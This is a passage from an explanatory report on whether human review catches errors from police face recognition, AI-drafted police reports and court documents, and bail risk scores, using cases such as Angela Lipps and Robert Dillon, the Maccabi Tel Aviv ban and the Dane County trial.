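The supervisor in step 6 has to determine what evidence still links this person to the offence without the face match. The supervisor must also set aside anything that depends on the same resemblance, including the examiners' opinions and the detective's own view of the two faces. A fingerprint at the scene would still count, as would a payment from the suspect's bank card or stolen goods in his garage.

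Evidence that detectives found only because the match gave them a name can still count as corroboration if the match didn't influence what the evidence shows. A phone company's location records, for example, don't depend on how much a customer looks like the robber. If the match is wrong, the records will usually place the customer's phone away from the robbery.

The remaining evidence also has to narrow down who could have committed the crime. A suspect may live in the city where the robbery took place, but so do many thousands of innocent people. A supervisor could ask the detective roughly how many people each fact would fit, and refuse to approve an arrest if the answer is most of the neighbourhood.

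Some enquiries, such as phoning the suspect, may prompt him to run or destroy evidence if he is guilty, so detectives may prefer to check records first. If someone is in immediate danger, police may have to stop the suspect before they finish checking. Even then, they can question him before deciding whether to arrest him.

### Why a line-up repeats the match

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the suspect came from a face search, the software selected him because he resembles the offender, while police chose the fillers only because they resemble him. His face is therefore likely to be the closest to the one the witness remembers, even if he is innocent. Lawyers for a man arrested after such a line-up make this argument in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint from the American Civil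 Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida, a civil rights group.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a lookalike can weaken line-up evidence. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike found by a face search, whom the witness picks 40% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt only to 60% (0.6 ÷ 1.0).

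The witness may be honest and completely certain but still wrong, so a detective can't rule out a mistaken identification by asking how sure she is. Choosing lineup fillers that the software also rates as close to the offender's image might help, but a force would need to test that first. Until then, police should have independent evidence against the suspect before they show his picture to a witness.

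### Angela Lipps

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when a face search produced Lipps's name. IBTimes UK's *AI News* says the software was Clearview AI and the search image came from a fake ID. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* says the image came from the bank's surveillance video. If it came from the ID, even a correct match might have identified someone whose photograph the fraudster had used, rather than the fraudster.

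A detective reviewed the match by comparing the search image with Lipps's social media and driver's licence photograph. These pictures could help show whether she looked like the woman in the search image, but not whether she had been in Fargo.

US Marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota, and no one interviewed her properly until 19 December. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, when the bank fraud took place. The case ended on 24 December. The detectives could have asked for those records before they applied for a warrant, and Lipps might have told them where to look if they had phoned her.

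Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, first said his force had used the right safeguards. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that he later apologised and announced new rules for face searches. He had learned only that March, eight months after the arrest, that the match came from a neighbouring department's software, not a state database. He would have known this at once from a record of the search, as in step 2.

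### Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson

Robert Dillon's lawsuit against the police describes his case in detail, but gives only his side. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force, submitted images of the suspect to a face search system used across Florida. He reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU of Florida alleges that Walters didn't check the quality of the images, get a second opinion or mention any other candidates.

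The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage and phoned him. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A guilty man might also have denied being there, so the call alone couldn't clear him. But O'Connell could have checked the footage for the scar and, according to the complaint, didn't.

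Other checks also suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. Number plate cameras had recorded neither of his vehicles in the county around the day of the offence. He could have travelled by other means, but the restaurant's manager had also described the suspect as a regular customer, which is unlikely for a man who lives 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the suspect had probably ordered online or through an app. If so, McDonald's might have had the suspect's phone number or payment details, but the police never asked for them.

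Instead, police showed the manager a line-up that included Dillon, and she picked him. The warrant application included her choice and the match but left out the phone call, the number plate search and the description of a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, more than seven months after the match, so police had plenty of time for further checks. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks of the arrest, according to Good Morning America.

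The Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule that a match was only a lead and that officers must determine identity themselves. According to the complaint, the rule didn't say what evidence they needed. So an officer could follow it by looking at the two faces the software had compared and agreeing with the match.

Jalil Richardson's case also involved the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In April 2025, a man reported that he had bought a stolen car in a supermarket car park. Investigators had surveillance footage and information from a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale, and software gave an 85% match to Richardson, according to TheGrio (2026). AfroTech reports that investigators compared the footage with a photograph of him, and that the buyer then picked him from a photo line-up. The buyer had dealt with the seller in person, so he may have been a better witness than the restaurant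 manager, but his line-up had the same flaw.

Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away. According to Futurism, he told a local broadcaster that nobody had contacted him or checked whether he was in Florida. Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida* says one of the two men arrested in the Florida cases shared work timesheets as evidence. This was presumably Richardson, since Dillon worked for himself. A call to his employer might have cleared him before he spent a month in jail in North Carolina and another 50 days in Jacksonville.

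Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The sheriff's office said the match had been only one part of the investigation. If the other part was the line-up, that evidence also depended on the match.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

By June 2026, the ACLU of Florida had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police relied on a false match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted Richardson's case as the 14th, according to Futurism.

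The true number is probably higher, because some cases take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 at the request of officers in Maryland, but her case became public only in April 2026. Many of the known victims lived far from the crime. One reason may be that large databases return lookalikes from anywhere. Another may be that someone who was hundreds of miles away can prove it, while someone who was home alone near the crime may never clear his name.

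Calculating an error rate from the 15 known mistaken arrests would require knowing how many matches led to arrests. The Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, so mistaken arrests could be rare, or most of them may never become public.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have national rules for auditing face searches, but many forces don't follow them. In November 2026, HMICFRS, which inspects those forces, reported on searches of stored photographs by police and the National Crime Agency. UK law enforcement makes more than 300,000 of these search requests a year.

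Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and the Home Office's survey of database users found the same mistake. Inspectors found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators understood the software's limits least and were more likely to request searches. A force therefore can't assume that the detective who receives a match will know what to do next.

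The first step in the procedure was also unreliable. Auditors found that users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage.

Police leaders had also chosen to give reviewers more false matches to catch. After the National Physical Laboratory's tests revealed the algorithm's bias in 2024, the police raised the threshold for how similar a face had to be to count as a possible match. This reduced both false and correct matches. After officers complained about the effect on their work, the police lowered the threshold again, in the same month that they told chief constables about the increase. A lower threshold can be reasonable if people check each match carefully, but the inspectors found that this didn't always happen.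 They couldn't be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records. The table shows the returns police leaders collected, as reported in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

| Audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
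| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so each force probably appears once. If so, 12 forces audited enough files, which is better than the figure of two suggests, but the other 31 either didn't or couldn't show that they had. Even a complete audit may reveal little in a small force. A force with 1,000 searches a year would examine ten files. If its detectives had failed to corroborate one match in 20, there would be about a 60% chance that none of those ten files included such a case.

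Supervision also varied. Some forces had their own policies and safeguards, while others relied on limited national guidance. HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, including clear supervision of searches and better training for investigators. It set out what it wants done by the end of June 2027: every force should have a policy, officials should review the audit requirements, and the College of Policing should review training for database users and add guidance to national investigator training. It also wants mandatory training and a national face search system by December 2027, and independent oversight of all police face recognition.

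Training will help less when a detective knows that a match isn't evidence but is convinced by the resemblance. Inspectors also recommended a statutory code of practice, which the Home Office could use to require a supervisor to record, before any arrest, what corroborates the match.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been auditing police forces, starting with South Wales and Gwent (ICO, 2025) and later Essex and Leicestershire. Across five forces, the ICO found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

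London's Metropolitan Police showed the same pattern. The ICO made 11 recommendations about its live cameras and 18 about its searches of stored photographs, and the three it marked urgent were all about the searches. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's data protection officer appeared detached from overseeing these searches. The ICO still rated both uses "reasonable" overall.

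Staff in London said they searched the national database only when the force's own system found no match, and the ICO found that they hadn't documented this process well enough. This order helps protect privacy by limiting how many people's photographs each search covers. But a failed first search suggests that the offender may not be on file at all, and a second database adds more people who look like the offender. The examiner and the detective should therefore know about any earlier search that found nothing.

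An ICO rating shows how well a force handles personal data, not whether its examiners choose the right face. A force could delete every image on time and keep perfect records, but still arrest people on the strength of a face match alone.

### Detroit's rules and its nine searches

Detroit has some of the strictest rules in the United States because it has had several of the known wrongful arrests. Its police jailed Robert Williams for about 30 hours in January 2020 after a false match and a line-up. In February 2023, nearly three years after his case became public, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, also after a false match and a line-up.

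Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can put that person's photograph in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. Indiana also bans arrests based only on a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU of Florida.

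Detroit's police ran 100 face searches in 2023 and only nine in 2025. This 91% drop suggests that detectives largely stopped using the tool, perhaps because a match no longer led quickly to an arrest. The rules might have worked by discouraging searches that were unlikely to lead to a sound case, but they mainly restrict what police do after a match. Detectives could have kept searching about as often and reviewed the results more carefully, so that fewer matches led to line-ups and arrests.

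The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists no wrongful arrest by Detroit police after Woodruff's, but that doesn't settle whether review has improved. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, as the single known case in 2023 would suggest, nine searches would produce no wrongful arrests about 91% of the time, even if review had not improved.

Detectives might also be getting matches from other agencies. Fargo police got one from a neighbouring department, and a New York police investigator had a fire department official run a Clearview search that broke police policy. Nothing suggests that Detroit's officers have done this, but a count of the department's own searches wouldn't include searches run by other agencies.

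To find out whether review has improved, Detroit could publish how many matches its examiners rejected, how many its detectives dropped for lack of other evidence, and how many led to charges that held up. At nine searches a year, this would take many years. The city could learn more quickly by giving its examiners and supervisors old cases with known outcomes and seeing which arrests they would approve. It should also check whether detectives now leave solvable crimes unsolved. If they don't, Detroit may have lost little by almost giving up face searches. Either way, the change has reduced the number of innocent people whom a search could bring to a detective's attention.

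## Reviewing police reports and court documents drafted by AI

Some police officers now start their arrest reports from a draft that software has written. Police intelligence staff and judges' assistants have also used chatbots for research or drafting. Unlike a face match, a draft has no similarity score or cut-off, and a false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. The reviewer is usually the person who signs the document, and may have used the tool to save the effort of writing it.

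A quick read is a weak check. Suppose, for illustration, that one sentence in 200 is false and a typical report has 40 sentences. Then 99.5% of the sentences an officer reads will be correct, but about 18% of the reports will contain at least one false sentence (1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18), and that sentence may be the one that says a driver agreed to a search.

### What an officer checks in a Draft One report

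Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from body camera audio, according to beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, which relays an Ars Technica article. Officers are supposed to correct mistakes in the drafts, look for bias and add important context.

Because the tool works from sound, the officer has to add anything nobody described aloud, such as a man reaching into his jacket. The draft may also attribute a passenger's words, such as "I had two beers," to the driver, and the sentence will still look normal. Unlike a judge reading a risk score, the officer was there and may remember who spoke. But an officer who reads a fluent account before recalling the incident may later find it hard to say which details came from memory.

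The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) examined police records, software settings and Axon's user manuals in 2025. It found that readers often can't tell which parts of a finished report the software wrote and which the officer wrote. EFF adds that no record shows whether a falsehood in a report came from the officer or the AI. EFF opposes police use of these tools, but this finding rests largely on documents from the agencies and Axon. In court, an officer caught with a false sentence could blame the software, and nobody could check. A supervisor also can't see whether an officer corrects the drafts or just signs them.

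Supporters of these tools mostly point to time savings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for California's legislature. Measuring only time would reveal little about the quality of review, since an officer can finish faster by not replaying the recording. EFF's investigation doesn't measure how many errors officers catch either. The experiments on deference described earlier used scores, labels and recommendations, so an agency can't use them to estimate how many invented sentences an officer or a clerk would notice in a page of prose.

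### California's rules on disclosure and drafts

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. New statutes in California normally take effect the following 1 January, so the law should have applied throughout 2026. Each police agency must have a policy with these requirements:

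- **Disclosure.** The report names every AI program the officer used and states that AI wrote it fully or in part. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lets agencies put this on each page or in the body of the text.
- **Signature.** The officer signs to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".
- **First draft.** The agency keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The California Legislature defines this draft as the one "produced solely by AI", so an agency can't save a version the officer has already corrected and call it the first.
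- **Audit trail.** The agency records who used the AI and any footage that went into the report.

A defence lawyer who has both the AI draft and the signed report can see what the officer changed. If a false sentence appears in both, the software wrote it and the officer signed the report without removing it. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because the officer may have checked every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it.

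Under the law, the draft is also not considered the officer's statement, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Without this rule, a lawyer could present each correction as the officer changing his story, which would give officers a reason not to correct the draft.

Signing the report makes the officer answerable for errors but doesn't require replaying the recording. Because the law defines an official report as the final version the officer signs, the law may not cover an intelligence briefing that draws on a chatbot.

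The Associated Press called California the first state to require officers to disclose their use of AI in reports, but EFF had already named Utah as a state passing laws to restrain AI report-writing tools.

### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body that advises on events at sports grounds, told Aston Villa that it should give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match between the two clubs. West Midlands Police had recommended this. The decision drew heavy criticism, and the police sent the group a written report on 24 October to justify it. In the report, they said that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

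*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report. One person in the force told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning something the software had invented. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that Copilot had also produced some of the claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam.

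People added errors of their own. The report said that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, a figure that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

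Several people had a chance to catch these errors. The officer in charge of planning the policing of the match prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it before it went to the advisory group. But the people whose job was to validate the claims never saw all of them. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation had played no part in preparing the report.

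The false claims also fitted what the force already believed. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the police assessed Maccabi's supporters, but found no evidence that antisemitism had. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the advisory group too, because it had not challenged the police even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Members of such a group might reasonably assume that the police have checked their own intelligence, and a commander might assume that the researcher has checked it.

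Nobody had authorised the researcher to use Copilot. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's chair told the House of Commons that the force was still considering whether to allow AI. On 1 December, Guildford denied to the committee that the West Ham match had come from an AI search and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January, he said it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this on 12 January. By his second appearance, others in the force knew about Copilot but hadn't told him. If the report had listed a source for each claim, he could have found out for himself where the match came from before the first hearing.

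The false match can't have caused the original ban, since it first appeared in the report eight days later. But the advisory group intended to use that report to reconsider the decision. The group had also received a commander's letter dated 10 October, six days before the ban, which the committee found included information from an AI search. Other evidence of risk, including threats to Maccabi's supporters, might have led to the same decision without any of the AI material.

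In August 2026, the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford, who had retired by then, allegedly failed to make sure others had scrutinised the report. The watchdog hasn't decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

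The force has since paused its use of Copilot, according to The Jewish Chronicle. A pause would not have prevented the errors people made themselves, and a researcher had already used the tool without permission.

### Two court orders that skipped their review

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in civil cases in the summer of 2025 after their staff had used AI. One of them, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case involving a teachers' federation. MeriTalk reports that the order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case.

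A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the court file. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that his office normally puts every draft through several reviews, including citation checks, but that this time an early draft went onto the public record by mistake. The court replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

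In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused on 30 June to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the company CorMedix. A law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for legal research on the ruling. Neals wrote that his office banned such use but had told staff so only verbally, and that the intern had not disclosed it. A lawyer for the company found misattributed quotations and mistakes about earlier court decisions in the ruling, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

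The lawyer's letter to the court didn't mention AI. The lawyer could spot the errors in the quotations and cases without knowing what had written them. Neals issued a corrected ruling in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was sound could therefore have approved the first version with its invented quotations.

*Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (Reuters, 2025) reports that neither ruling had been through the usual review. The cases therefore show what happens when nobody checks a draft, but not how many errors a careful clerk would have missed. Both judges had signed their rulings (The Washington Times, 2025), so a signature is weak evidence that anyone checked the document. The same could be true of an officer's signature under SB 524.

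In both cases, the opposing side found the mistakes. Lawyers in a civil case read a ruling closely and have a strong reason to challenge it. A police report may not get that kind of scrutiny until long after it has helped to justify an arrest.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Checking the printouts would reveal an invented precedent but not the four irrelevant declarations, which a clerk could find only by opening the case file. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. But the federal courts' administrative office allows staff to use and experiment with AI under its interim guidance of July 2025, which suggests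 that they consider whether to disclose that use.

A written ban is easier to enforce than a verbal one, but it can't guarantee that every draft is free of AI text. The second reader should check the facts and citations even if the drafter says no AI was involved.

### Checks that fit a drafted text

The drafter should attach a source to every factual statement, and the reviewer should open that source. For a police report, the source might be a minute of the recording or the officer's memory, labeled as memory. If nobody can find a source for a statement, the statement should be removed. The table lists the source to open for each kind of statement.

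| Statement in the draft | What the reviewer opens | Example of an error this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Words someone spoke | The recording, at that minute | A passenger's words given to the driver |
| Something the officer saw | The video, or notes the officer made before reading the draft | A movement that never happened |
| A past event | A record that doesn't come from the AI tool | The match against West Ham |
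| A party or witness in a case | The court file | The four declarations in Mississippi |
| A statute or earlier ruling | The text itself, at the quoted passage | The false quotations in the CorMedix ruling |

Asking the same chatbot whether its citation is real doesn't count as opening the source. Commercial citation checkers may also use AI. Wingate notes that his supplier's checker does, and that his clerks verify its results.

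An officer needs 40 minutes to check a draft against a 40-minute recording, which could use up whatever time the draft had saved. An agency that can't do this for every report could require it for the statements most likely to decide a case, such as a confession, a consent to a search or the reason an officer used force.

The officer should write down the main events before opening the draft and then compare the draft with those notes, because tracing its statements to their sources won't reveal what it left out. If the officer noted that the suspect was bleeding and the draft omits this, the officer can add it.

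Agencies outside California should also keep the first draft. When staff use a chatbot for research, the agency should save the questions and answers and label any AI material that goes into a briefing. A commander who sees the label will know that a fixture or a crowd figure still needs checking.

Someone other than the drafter should check the text against its sources. For a police report, the checker could be a supervisor with access to the recording. For an intelligence briefing, it should be someone with no stake in the recommendation. Spot checks can easily miss a single invented statement. If one of 40 statements is false, a supervisor who checks ten at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. The supervisor should first check every statement that could justify an arrest or a charge, then sample the rest at random.

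## Whether human review changes outcomes in court

Reviewers can check drafted text against a recording, but they cannot tell from a court file whether a bail decision was right. To find out whether risk scores improve judges' decisions, and whether judges improve on the scores, researchers have to compare outcomes for many defendants under different arrangements. Most of the evidence comes from American courts, including two experiments that randomized whether the judge saw a score.

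### The effect of advice and the effect of review

Giving judges an algorithm's score may change their decisions, and the effect of this advice is the difference between what they decide with the score and without it. Letting judges overrule the algorithm's recommendations may also change what happens to defendants. To find the effect of this review, judges' decisions with the score are compared with what would happen if the court followed every recommendation.

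Human review can change outcomes even when a tool's advice doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 40 out of 100 defendants, and judges jail 25 whether or not they see the recommendations. The advice hasn't changed the number of people in jail, but the judges' review has kept 15 people out compared with following the tool automatically.

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
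|---|---|
| What does the advice change? | Judges with the score against judges without it |
| What does the review change? | Judges with the score against recommendations followed automatically |
| Who decides better alone? | Judges without the score against recommendations followed automatically |

Some of the most striking claims for risk tools rest on the comparison in the last row. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing bail judges with an algorithm and found that this could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A court that gives the same algorithm's advice to a judge may benefit much less, or not at all, because the judge can disregard it.

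### How the Dane County trial worked

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomised trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe it was the first real-world trial of how such scores affect judges (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the score for all of them. They printed the score and its recommendation for the bail hearing only if the case number was even.

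Court commissioners, whom the research papers call judges, made the decisions. They always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes a defence lawyer told them about the person's job and family. The trial therefore tested what a score adds to an ordinary hearing. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers on both sides saw the score when the commissioner did. Any effect could therefore have come partly from changes in what the lawyers argued.

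*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Judge's decision | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the tool recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond, though the tool recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, though the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
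| Cash bail, as the tool recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who never saw the score's recommendation still made the recommended decision 70% of the time. Seeing it raised that rate by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate for judges who had the score, which contradicts the trial's own counts.

When the tool recommended cash bail, judges set it in 52% of cases if they had the recommendation and in 43% if they didn't. Judges gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score changed who received cash bail without making judges harsher or more lenient overall.

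A hearing in the county shows how the score could influence a decision. PBS Wisconsin reported on a man with three pending cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The official in charge thought it was a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." We can't tell whether the score changed the official's estimate of the risk or made it easier to justify a decision he already favoured.

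### Whether the advice reduced errors

In this trial, a false positive was cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative was a signature bond for someone who was then arrested. The selective labels problem hides the false positives, but the random assignment still lets researchers compare the two groups:

1. Count the people in each group who received a signature bond and were arrested again. These are the false negatives.
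2. Count the people in each group who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble.
3. Chance alone divided the cases, so each group should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges in one group gave signature bonds to more of these people, they must have given cash bail to fewer of them. The gap in step 2 therefore reveals the gap in false positives.

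In the counts Imai and colleagues published, 22.4% of the people in the group without the score received a signature bond and were arrested again, compared with 21.3% in the group with it. Another 52.4% of the group without the score and 53.1% of the group with it received a signature bond and were not arrested again. The score therefore appears to have reduced false negatives by 1.1 percentage points and false positives by 0.7.

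Groups of this size could easily differ by three or four points by chance, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The later analysis of slightly updated data found no significant change in errors about new arrests, violent crime or missed court dates.

In the full trial, Danser and colleagues found that 28% of cases with the score led to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of those without it. They also found no significant difference in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. But the score did change some decisions. Among people with a high score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available at the hearing, compared with 58% when it was not.

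The county acted before these results were available. In a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The summary of the final report came out four years later.

### What the judges' review changed

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the score alone. But the researchers had the score's recommendation for every case, so they could estimate what would have happened if the court had followed it.

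When the judge and the tool agreed, following the tool would have made no difference. When the judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, the researchers could see the outcome, and if the person stayed out of trouble, cash bail would have been a mistake. The 159 cases in which the judge set cash bail although the tool recommended a signature bond were harder to assess. The researchers worked out the best and worst possible results for these cases, which made up only 8% of the total, so the range was narrow enough to be useful.

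Following the tool's recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges' decisions did, and more errors overall about violent crime. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. These results held whether or not the judges had seen the score. Among the 948 people whose judges had the score, the tool recommended cash bail for 335 and the judges imposed it on 243, so their review spared about one person in ten from cash bail.

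The Dane County trial shows that the judges improved on the rule the county had written, but not that they were better at predicting crime. The comparison also depends on the tool's cut-off, and the county might have avoided some unnecessary cash bail by moving it. The result therefore need not contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. Their study compared the two at the same release rate, so it measured only how well each ranked defendants by risk.

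The judges' advantage also depends on how much weight a false positive (an unnecessary cash bail) is given relative to a missed offender. The results favoured the judges when this ratio was at least 0.35 for violent crime and at least 1.63 for missed court dates. Below those ratios, it was unclear which was better. The results never favoured the tool alone, even when the researchers gave a missed offender 100 times the weight of an unnecessary cash bail.

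The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too chose cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is now well out of date, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

They then looked for cases where seeing the score would help a judge. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

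### Judges in Utah were harsher than the score

Imai and colleagues ran a second trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases. Judges set cash bail against the tool's recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases without the score and 46.1% with it. They released people without cash bail against the tool's advice in about 5% of cases in each group.

These figures imply that agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. But in Utah the change was mostly toward releasing people without cash bail, and the share released this way rose from about 18% to 24%. The change could be called small or large, since it affected about one case in 20 but increased such releases by nearly 30%. Rearrest rates over two years work out at roughly 16% without the score and 17% with it, a gap that could be due to chance.

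In Utah, judges' review reduced releases without cash bail, the opposite of its effect in Dane County, Wisconsin. Following every recommendation would have released about 64% of people without cash bail, but judges who had the score released 24%. This may be because Utah's judges decided from files alone, while Dane County's judges held a hearing with lawyers. Local custom and different cut-offs could also explain the difference. A defence lawyer might reasonably want a judge to review the tool's recommendation in Dane County but prefer the court to follow it in Utah.

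Whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. In Imai and colleagues' analysis, the results favoured giving judges the score more often when cash bail was assumed to be more harmful.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

A tool can change decisions without giving judges new information about risk. Kentucky's judges already received predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. Megan Stevenson studied the policy's overall effects in 2018, but the policy changed several things at once. Albright (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

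She compared people with low or moderate scores, who now had a lenient recommendation, with people with high scores, who had none. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the low and moderate group relative to the high-score group. Among people close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the rise was about 40%.

The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so part of this rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimated that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

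She also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, even though a judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a judge releases someone without a recommendation and the person commits a crime, the judge is responsible. If the tool recommended release, some of the responsibility falls on whoever designed it. McLaughlin and Spiess built this kind of personal consequence into their model of judges.

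Her results fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may also have taken a recommendation in a new state policy as a sign of what lawmakers wanted and deferred to it. Either way, whoever writes the recommendation can change what happens to defendants without improving the prediction.

That influence can also spread mistakes. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of errors in calculating recommended sentences under official guidelines. Judges' sentences changed in response to recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low, which suggests that an official number can mislead judges even when it comes from a paper worksheet.

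Albright also cites Hausman, who found that releases from US immigration detention fell by 50% after the immigration agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the recommendations alone.

Kentucky's average increase in leniency also hides the growing racial gap in release that Pruss described.

### Sentencing in Virginia

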